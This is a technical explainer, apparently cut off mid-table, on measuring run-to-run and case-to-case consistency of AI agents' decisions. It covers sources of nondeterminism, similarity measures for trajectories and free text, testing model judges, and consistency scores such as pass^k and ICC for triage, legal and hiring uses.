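# Measuring how consistently AI agents decide, with test protocols for medicine, law and hiring

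## What varies when the same agent is asked twice

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually calling tools such as a search engine or a database, and ends with an answer or an action. An agent given the same task twice may give a different answer or take a different action the second time. Consistency testing measures how often this happens, and whether an agent treats two situations alike when they differ only in details that should not matter.

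*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes one such pair of attempts. The task was a small software repair that required adding a method to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its randomness setting at zero. Both attempts produced the same reasoning for the first 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They diverged at the 94th, after which the first attempt went on to search for the component by name and the second to look around the source code. The first then searched inside a single file, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

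A task like this one is a case, and a complete attempt at it from a fresh start is a run. The steps and tool calls in a run make up its trajectory. The decision is the part of the output that has consequences, which is the patch in this task, the triage level in a hospital and the shortlist in hiring.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one token, appends it and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the output is complete. In an agent, when the generated text contains a request for a tool, the software also runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

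The first source of variation is deliberate randomness in how the software picks each token. It normally draws at random in proportion to the tokens' probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a triage agent is about to write its urgency level, with a 60% probability of "urgent" and 40% of "routine". At temperature 1, two independent runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and the runs still disagree 43% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

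Draws like these add up to visible differences in how agents behave. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents on four models with 200 factual questions, running each question ten times at temperature 0.7. The ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

Users cannot always set the temperature to zero to make an agent's answers more repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and notes that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Where the setting is available, identical input can still produce different output.

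### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

This happens because computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A calculator that keeps three significant digits works out 1,000 + 4 as 1,004 but stores 1,000, and after adding another 4 it still shows 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it works out 1,000 + 8 as 1,008 and stores 1,010.

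Models commonly run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total in either order.

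Errors of this size rarely matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show an example in two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Because the model always chose the most likely token, the answers differed at that word, and everything after it was generated from different text.

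Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, rejects that explanation because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits each time. The paper attributes the change to batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch varies with traffic, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. The arithmetic for the same request can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet times. The server is deterministic in the strict sense that the same set of simultaneous requests would give the same outputs, but users can't control which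 other requests are processed with theirs.

He tested this by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. He got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". He then replaced the addition routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on a fixed machine.

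Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, more than 90% of the answers on a 500-problem mathematics test diverged somewhere between set-ups in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. On a competition test, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and practically zero in FP32. The competition test has only 30 problems, however, so 9 points is about three of them. On the 500-problem test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. A steady accuracy score is only weak evidence of consistent answers, because an answer that turns from right to wrong cancels one that turns from wrong to right.

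Many of these divergences are harmless. The eight odd completions, for example, were as correct as the rest, since Queens is in New York City. How often the final answer changes is closer to what a patient or an applicant would care about. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server running SGLang, a common program for serving models, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Those problems have clear right answers. Close judgement calls probably bring a model near a tie between answers more often, though this experiment cannot show that.

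Serving software can now fix the order of addition, but someone has to switch the feature on. As of late 2026, *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used serving program vLLM, still lists the feature as a beta that may reduce performance, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its equivalent as disabled by default. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' own modes took between 1.59 and 10.3 times the normal time per token, although their replacement method reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving has largely stayed in debugging and verification. Whoever runs the server controls the setting, so an organisation that rents a model over the internet cannot assume that it is on.

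### Tools, failures and updates

An agent's answers can also vary because its tools return live data, a source of variation that a plain chatbot lacks. Between two runs, a search engine may change how it ranks pages, a drug database may add an entry, or another user may edit a record. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits and unstable replies from outside services among the causes of differences between runs, along with the configuration and version of the servers that connect a model to its tools.

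When a tool fails, the software around the model may retry at once, wait and retry, or give up after a fixed time, and each choice leaves different text for the model to continue from. Mustahsan and colleagues cut off each query after 120 seconds and counted failed runs as wrong answers. This reflects deployment fairly, but it also means a congested network can cause a run that would have been correct to be counted as wrong, even though the model hasn't changed.

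Some tools keep changes made in earlier runs. If an agent books an appointment in its first run, the calendar has one fewer open slot in the second, and the two runs are no longer attempts at the same case. Mehta avoided this by using only tools that read from a fixed collection of documents. Anyone who tests an agent that writes to a database has to restore the database before each run.

The slowest source of variation is change in the system itself. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and the operator may edit the instructions or upgrade a tool. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a different GPU model, driver version or software library can also alter the low-level arithmetic. Runs made before and after such a change come from two different systems, so a difference between them is little evidence of how variable either system is. A tester therefore needs to record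 the versions, keep them fixed within a test and repeat the test after an update.

### How one early word grows

In a short answer, one changed token often makes no difference. It matters more for agents because the output of each step becomes the input of the next. In the Django case, a slightly different phrase led to a different search, which returned different text. From then on, the model was continuing a different document in each run, and nothing in the loop made the runs converge again.

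He's experiment shows how differences between runs can grow even without tools. At the 103rd token, 99.2% of the completions still agreed. By the 1,000th token, the most common text appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 completions. An agent's trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens, and every tool call brings in outside data. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) adds that small differences in what a tool returns can make runs diverge even when the choice of tokens is deterministic, so perfect arithmetic would not guarantee consistent runs.

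Runs of the same agent often diverge early, but how often depends heavily on the model. In the study of 60,000 coding runs that includes the Django case, one agent's runs first differed at a median of token 5 with ordinary sampling and token 56 at temperature zero. Mehta found that runs of an agent using Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

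### Inconsistency and error

Everything so far concerns run-to-run variability, the differences between runs of the identical case. Case-to-case inconsistency occurs when an agent treats two cases differently although they differ only in ways that should not affect the decision. For example, a triage agent might rate a patient "urgent" when the note lists the symptoms first and "routine" when it lists the medication first. Rabanser and colleagues measure the two separately. To test for case-to-case inconsistency, they reword instructions without changing the meaning, as with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They find that sensitivity to such rewording varies substantially between models.

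The difference matters because fixing one problem can leave the other in place. With the order of addition fixed and the temperature at zero, the model itself returns the same text for the same note every time. But if "urgent" and "routine" were almost tied, they still are, and reordering a sentence in the note can change the answer as easily as a busy server did. A fixed random seed, which makes the draws above temperature zero repeatable, has the same weakness. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the user supplies another. An applicant whom the agent rejects under seed 42 might have made the shortlist under seed 43, and a test that uses only seed 42 can't detect this.

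Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Over 100 cases, one agent might get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong in every run, while another has an 80% chance of being right on each case in each run. The first is perfectly repeatable. If the second runs twice on the same case, it will be right once and wrong once 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Which agent is worse depends on the use. A reviewer can find the cases the first agent gets wrong and send such cases to a person, but the same people lose every time, whereas the second agent's errors fall at random.

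Real agents mix the two patterns. Mehta counted an agent as consistent on a question when ten runs produced at most two different action sequences. On 5.5 to 10% of questions, the agent was consistent but its majority answer was wrong. These questions made up 61% of errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, and 25% for Llama. Mehta attributes this to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a wrong path, which it takes again on the next run. The count is somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers over spelling, which accounted for about 30% of the apparent cases on the hardest questions.

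Agents are still more likely to be right when their runs agree. In the same experiment, they were right on 82 to 87% of the consistent questions and on 41 to 65% of those with four or more action sequences. Part of that gap exists because easy questions are easier to answer both correctly and consistently. More capable models are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suspect this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task to choose from.

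Having several good ways to solve a task is not in itself a defect. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them. Runs can differ in either, or in the wording of the final response, and still reach the same decision. If both Django runs had produced a working patch, few users would have minded that one searched a file and the other a directory. Rabanser and colleagues accept that identical trajectories may even be undesirable in open-ended creative work. They also point out that varying action sequences make compliance auditing harder, so a hospital or a court may have reason to care about the path even when every run reaches the same decision.

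## Deciding when two outputs count as the same

Before comparing two runs of the same case, a tester has to choose whether to compare the decision, the trajectory, the arguments the agent passed to its tools, or the text it wrote. This choice can change the result greatly. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) asked five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero. On questions about whether a path ends where it began, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but the same response word for word for only 46.0%. On questions about humorous edits of film and band names, the figures were 95.2% and zero.

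The decision is usually the layer to compare first, because it reaches the patient or the applicant. The trajectory matters for auditing. For example, a hospital that requires a drug check before every triage decision needs to know whether the agent made that check in every run. The trajectory also matters when the steps themselves have effects. Abel Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gives the examples of duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events.

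An action's arguments matter when they affect its consequences, as a dose or the recipient of a letter does. The exact text matters least often. It matters when a person will act on the wording, as with a legal opinion, or when other software has to parse it.

### Coding the decision

To compare decisions, the tester gives each output a code from a fixed list and counts two runs as the same if their codes are equal:

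match(a, b) = 1 if code(a) = code(b), and 0 otherwise

All the scores in the next section are calculated from these codes. The tester should finalize the list of codes before the test, because merging two triage levels afterwards can make an inconsistent agent look consistent. The list also needs a code for "no decision". If the tester drops the runs in which the agent refused or timed out, an agent that makes the same decision nine times and refuses once will appear perfectly consistent.

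Extracting the decision from prose can introduce errors. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a common rule that takes the last capital letter in a response as the answer. The rule works on "The answer is C." but picks up a stray letter from a long justification. All three baseline systems scored below the 25% expected from guessing when this rule was used. Strict text matching can miss answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Mehta marked 81.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers correct when either the answer or the reference answer had to contain the other, but only 43.6% when the two had to match exactly. The simplest remedy is to make the agent submit its decision through a form or tool that accepts only the listed codes.

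### Comparing trajectories and arguments

Suppose a triage agent handles the same patient three times and decides "urgent" each time.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | get_record (patient: 118) | search_guideline (topic: chest pain; age: adult) | check_drugs (drug: warfarin) | set_level (level: urgent) |
| B | get_record (patient: 118) | check_drugs (drug: warfarin) | search_guideline (topic: chest pain; age: adult) | set_level (level: urgent) |
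| C | get_record (patient: 118) | search_guideline (topic: chest pain; age: 67) | search_guideline (topic: breathlessness; age: 67) | set_level (level: urgent) |

Edit distance compares the order of the tools. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tool names into the other. Both Yagubyan and Rabanser and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer list, so that

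tool-order similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer list)

Turning A into B takes two substitutions, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Turning A into C takes one, which gives 0.75.

Yagubyan compares the arguments in the two runs step by step. The score at each step is the number of argument values the runs share, divided by the number of different values across both runs. At step 2, A and C share "topic: chest pain" but differ on age, so they share one value out of three. Their four steps score 1, 1/3, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.58. A and B score 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.50, even though they passed identical arguments to every tool. Their score is low because the measure matches calls by position, a limitation Yagubyan acknowledges. Matching calls by tool name would avoid this problem.

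Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores order and compares how often each run used each type of action. Let P and Q be the shares of each action in the two runs, and M the average of P and Q. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where an action with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 for the same mix of actions and 1 for runs with no action in common. A and B used each of the four tools once, so their divergence is 0. C made half of its calls to the guideline search and none to the drug check, so its divergence from A is ½ × 0.104 + ½ × 0.208, or about 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the divergence from 1 to get a consistency score.

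| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the decision | 1 | 1 |
| Tool-order similarity | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Argument overlap | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1.00 | 0.84 |

C scores closer to A than B does on two of the four measures, even though B did everything A did in a different order and C never checked the patient's drugs. The divergence score ranks the pairs more sensibly here, but it would also stay at 1.00 if the agent set the triage level before checking the drugs. None of these measures distinguishes required steps from optional ones, so an auditor should test directly whether each run checked the drugs, and did so before the decision.

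### What repeated runs look like on these measures

Yagubyan wrote 19 office tasks, such as emailing a contact about a moved meeting, and built ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs. Tool-order similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, while under 5% of final responses matched word for word. Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from comparing arguments step by step. One extra call near the start shifts every later call by one position, which barely affects the tool-order score but can bring the argument score close to zero.

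Argument consistency depended heavily on how the task was worded. It was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.72 on the other tasks.

Yagubyan also split the model-task combinations into two halves by tool-order similarity. In the more similar half, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% in the other. The scoring method accounts for some of this correlation. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so omitting one could lower both correctness and similarity. Hard tasks could also lower both.

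Argument consistency had no significant link with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That is plausible for these tasks, where searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but it would be dangerous to assume for an agent that passes a dose to a prescribing tool.

Mehta's measure, the number of distinct action sequences in ten runs, is cruder. Two sequences count as different whether they differ by one call or have nothing in common, and longer runs have more chances to differ. The link Mehta found between consistency and correctness also weakens after adjusting for question difficulty. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy is then −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on most questions anyway. Mehta states that the data cannot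 establish causation.

Comparing only the first two tool calls is an easy way to find variation between runs, but a poor way to find wrong decisions. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences occurred within the first two steps, and recommends comparing just the first two tool calls with a reference run. Mehta tested whether agreement at the second step predicts which questions an agent will get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, second-step agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.60, whereas measures taken over whole runs scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

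Both studies rely mainly on short tasks with a few tools, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested. Mehta also tested 50 software repairs, which took an average of 10 to 82 steps per run, depending on the model. The four models ranked the same on these repairs as on the short questions when consistency was measured by how much the number of steps varied. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that agents repeat their mix of actions much more reliably than the order of those actions. A tester who measures only order will therefore find more inconsistency than one who measures only the mix.

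### Measuring free text

When an agent gives open-ended advice, there may be no list of codes to apply. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) faced this problem in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, where they asked five models to advise a president during a US-China crisis over Taiwan. They based their measure on BERTScore, an existing method for comparing the meaning of two texts.

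BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Software then finds the most similar token in the other text for each token, averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages into one score. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled this score, B, to run from about 0 to 1 and defined

inconsistency = average of 1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs of responses

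They collected 20 responses in each simulation, which makes 190 pairs.

The inconsistency scores were calibrated on answers to general questions that a model had rewritten in different ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering words or sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. Scores above 0.25 were taken to mean that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning. In the crisis simulation at temperature 1, all five models were more inconsistent than rewording alone would explain. One pair of GPT-4 responses scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the naval task force and authorising crews to use flares and sound cannons.

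The score can't show whether a difference between two texts matters. Because it averages over tokens, a short passage counts for less in a longer text. When Shrivastava and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each answer, the inconsistency score rose less for longer answers. A sentence that changes "withdraw" to "stay" would probably also have little effect on the score of a long answer. A tester can use the score to choose which pairs to read, then code the points that have consequences, such as whether each response advises withdrawal. Shrivastava and colleagues also read responses to verify the inconsistency. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their method is now more useful than their scores.

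### Testing a model judge before relying on it

Reading thousands of responses takes time, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs. A judge can sort free text into codes or decide whether two recommendations are equivalent. But its verdicts can vary from run to run, just as the agent's outputs can, so the tester may record a reversal that the agent never made.

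If a judge scores the same fixed set of outputs several times, any variation in its verdicts comes from the judge. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran this test on three open models, three times each. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is very common. If a judge picks the same label 95% of the time, two sets of its verdicts will match about 90.5% of the time by chance alone. Alpha was 0.79 for the best judge on a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, and 0.27 for the worst judge on a comparison of chatbot conversations. On that comparison, even the best judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

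For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between outputs, as opposed to differences between repeated scorings of the same output. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 for two small OpenAI models over 50 scorings. Averaging several scorings helps. If one scoring has an ICC of r, the average of k scorings has an ICC of

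kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 fixed solutions five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single scoring and 0.937 for the average of five, as the formula predicts.

A judge's consistency also depends on what it is assessing. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), judges of agent trajectories reached an alpha of 0.91 on tool selection and 0.93 on efficiency, but were less consistent on plan quality. With a good judge, the agent may be the larger source of variation. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of three recent models as judges and found that generating new responses caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rescoring the old ones. In that case, money is better spent on extra runs of the agent than on extra scorings.

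Two runs of an agent seldom produce the same wording, and rescoring identical text doesn't test whether wording alone changes a judge's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked judges which of two people a passage supported, if either, then asked again with typos, slang or missing punctuation in the passage. At realistic levels of noise, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7 to 2.1% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed 4.3 to 12.3%. The frozen set should therefore include some outputs in two wordings with the same meaning.

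A judge can give the same scores every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses three times each. The models gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. Repeating the scoring can't correct this kind of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge erred in its own direction, so more scorings made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the correct value.

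For this reason, the tester also needs experts to label a sample of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), for example, had experts score 100 responses blind and chose GPT-5 as the judge because GPT-5's scores correlated most strongly with the experts', at 0.76. For a consistency test, it makes sense to give the experts pairs of outputs and ask whether the two decisions are the same.

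The experts' labels provide two error rates that the tester can use to correct the results, an approach that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out for accuracy scores. Suppose the judge detects 90% of real reversals but also reports a reversal in 5% of pairs where the decision stayed the same. If an agent really reverses in 5% of pairs, the judge will report 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, which is nearly twice the true rate. To recover the true rate, the tester subtracts the false-alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two rates:

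(0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close, because the divisor is then near zero. The rates can also differ between the agents under test, for instance if one writes more clearly than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test in which several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence, in part because the judge barely distinguished right from wrong answers for one of them. Testers comparing two agents should therefore have experts label outputs from both.

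## Scoring repeated runs of one case

Suppose a triage agent handles the same patient 20 times and decides "urgent" in 14 runs and "routine" in 6. Experts agree that the case is urgent, so the 14 runs are correct. A tester can compute several scores from these counts, ranging from 0.13 to almost 1 because they measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised the one listed here as the Princeton score.

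| Score | This case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 70% | How often does the agent make its usual decision? |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.558 | How likely are two runs to reach the same decision? |
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | How widely do the decisions spread over the options? |
| pass@5 | 0.9996 | How likely is at least one of five runs to be correct? |
| pass^5 | 0.129 | How likely are all five runs to be correct? |
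| Princeton score | 0.16 | How far is the agent from tossing a coin? |

### Scores that ignore which decision is right

Stability is the share of runs that give the most common decision, here 14 of 20, or 70%. It is the easiest score to explain to a doctor or a manager, but it ignores how the other runs split. If the agent had decided "urgent" 14 times, "routine" 3 times and "emergency" 3 times, its stability would still be 70%.

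Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs whose decisions match. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. The 14 "urgent" runs make 91 matching pairs and the 6 "routine" runs make 15, so agreement is (91 + 15) ÷ 190, or 0.558. The other 44.2% of pairs are reversals. In the three-way split, agreement falls to 0.511, because "routine" and "emergency" don't match either.

Entropy measures how spread out the decisions are:

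entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of runs that give each decision. For shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is 0.36 + 0.52, or 0.88 bits. Entropy is 0 when every run agrees, 1 bit when the runs divide evenly between two decisions, and log₂ m when they divide evenly among m decisions. This makes it useful when an agent chooses from a long list, such as diagnosis codes. With only two options it is easy to misread. The triage agent reaches 88% of the maximum entropy even though it chooses "urgent" more than twice as often as "routine".

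### Scores that need a correct decision

For n runs of which c are correct, the two pass scores are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For pass^5, this amounts to drawing five of the 20 runs without putting any back. The chance that all five are correct is 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16, or 0.129. If "routine" were the correct level, pass^5 would drop to 0.0004, while stability, agreement and entropy would stay the same.

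pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the correct attempt afterwards, as automatic tests often can with a software patch. In triage, nobody knows which of five answers is right, and a patient normally gets only one. pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to the 2024 paper on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, suits work that has to go right every time. For the triage agent, it estimates the chance that five patients with this exact description would all get the correct level.

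Some testers raise the success rate to the power k, which gives 0.7⁵, or 0.168. Unlike counting combinations, this method gives too high an estimate on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

Averaging pass^k over many tasks also hides whether an agent fails some tasks every time or is unreliable on all of them. The data company Toloka reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that GPT-5.5 led 18 models on its office tasks with a pass^5 of 52%. An agent would get this score if it always succeeded on 52% of tasks and always failed the rest, or if it had an 87.7% chance of success on every task in every run, since 0.877⁵ is about 0.52. The ordinary success rate would be 52% for the first agent and about 88% for the second, so a tester should report it beside pass^k. Toloka has kept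 its test cases offline, which prevents models from learning them but also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

### The Princeton score and its bias

Rabanser and colleagues run each task K times and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. They then average over tasks. The score is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when they divide evenly. In the triage case, it is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. The scale is steep near the top. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs of a task scores 0.64 on it, and one that succeeds in 95% scores 0.81.

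The score counts only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers in five runs gets a perfect 1. A tester who cares about which decision the agent makes should compare decision codes instead.

The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. Let p now be the agent's true chance of success and p̂ the share that the tester observes in K runs. On average p̂ equals p, but it varies from test to test with variance p(1 − p)/K. The quantity 2p̂ − 1 therefore has an average of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p)/K. The expected square of any quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

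expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The last term is the bias. For an agent that decides by tossing a coin, the true score is 0 and the bias is 1/K, or 0.2 with five runs.

Counting the possible results gives the same answer. Five tosses all match with probability 1/16 and score 1. They split four to one with probability 5/16 and score 0.36, and three to two with probability 10/16 and score 0.04. The average score is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2.

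Pairwise agreement offers a way round the bias. Two independent runs both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so their expected agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The quantity

2 × pairwise agreement − 1

therefore has the right expected value with any number of runs from two upwards. For the triage case it is 0.116, compared with 0.16 before the correction. It can be negative for a single case, as with a three-to-two split, which gives −0.2. The tester should keep such values when averaging over cases, since replacing them with zero would bring back some of the bias. If there are m possible decisions instead of two, (m × agreement − 1) ÷ (m − 1) works in the same way. It is 0 on average for an agent that picks among them evenly at random, and 1 for one that never varies.

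Stability and entropy have the same weakness as the Princeton score. Here is how a coin-tossing agent would do in tests of five runs:

| Score | True value | Average result with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 50% | 69% |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.83 bits |
| Princeton score | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 × agreement − 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can correct a published Princeton score without the original data by multiplying its distance from 1 by 1.25, if each task was run five times. On the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 over 15 agents, or 0.44 to 0.84 after correction. If an agent attempts a task twice, one attempt succeeds and the other fails about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% for the most consistent.

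The study's formula has changed since its earlier versions. The preprint divided the sample variance between runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate. But the sample variance is larger than the observed spread by a factor of K/(K − 1), so the ratio exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed at all, and the software turned the resulting negative score into 0. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs ended alike. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a results page from before the correction, gives that model 0.538 on 26 customer-service tasks, which is 14 ÷ 26. The current formula would give each of the other 12 tasks 0.04 or 0.36, for a total score between 0.56 and 0.70. *New Paper*, the post in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75%, which is not comparable with the dashboard's 0.55 to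 0.87.

Princeton says the new formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate how the agent would behave in future ones. That is defensible for a leaderboard that gives every agent five runs per task, although the bias still favours erratic agents and so narrows the gaps between agents. A hospital deciding whether to use an agent cares about future runs, so it needs the unbiased version.

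### ICC and the choice of cases

Applied to an agent instead of a model judge, the intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between runs of the same case with the variation between cases. It therefore needs several cases, and a single patient can't have one. To calculate it, the tester codes "urgent" as 1 and "routine" as 0. The within-case variance is the variance of these codes over the runs of a case, averaged over all cases. The between-case variance measures how much the cases differ in their true chance of "urgent". Then

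ICC = between-case variance ÷ (between-case variance + within-case variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how reliably a single run of each case distinguishes between the cases. An ICC of 1 means that all the differences come from the cases, and 0 means that they all come from chance.

ICC depends partly on which cases the tester picks. Suppose an agent's within-case variance is 0.05. For a decision with two options, the chance that two runs of the same case disagree is twice the within-case variance, or 10% here. On a varied group of patients, the between-case variance might be 0.15, which gives an ICC of 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. On a group of similar patients, it might be 0.02, which gives 0.02 ÷ 0.07, or 0.29. Under the labels that Mustahsan and colleagues take from medical research, the first result would be good and the second poor, although the agent is equally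 inconsistent in both groups.

Lopsided decisions cause the same problem. With two options, the variances add up to q(1 − q), where q is the share of all decisions that go to one option. A total of 0.20 corresponds to a split of about 72% to 28%, and 0.07 to about 92% to 8%. A hiring agent that rejects 92% of applicants can therefore have a low ICC mainly because it rejects nearly everyone.

Mustahsan and colleagues applied ICC to GAIA, a set of questions that require general AI assistants to search the web, calculate and use other tools. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, which allows action sequences of any length, ICC was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. They concluded that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate.

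A reader can also calculate from their published variances how often two runs of the same question disagreed, with one right and the other wrong.

| GAIA level | Questions | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Pairs that disagree, GPT-4o | Pairs that disagree, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 | 12% | 13% |
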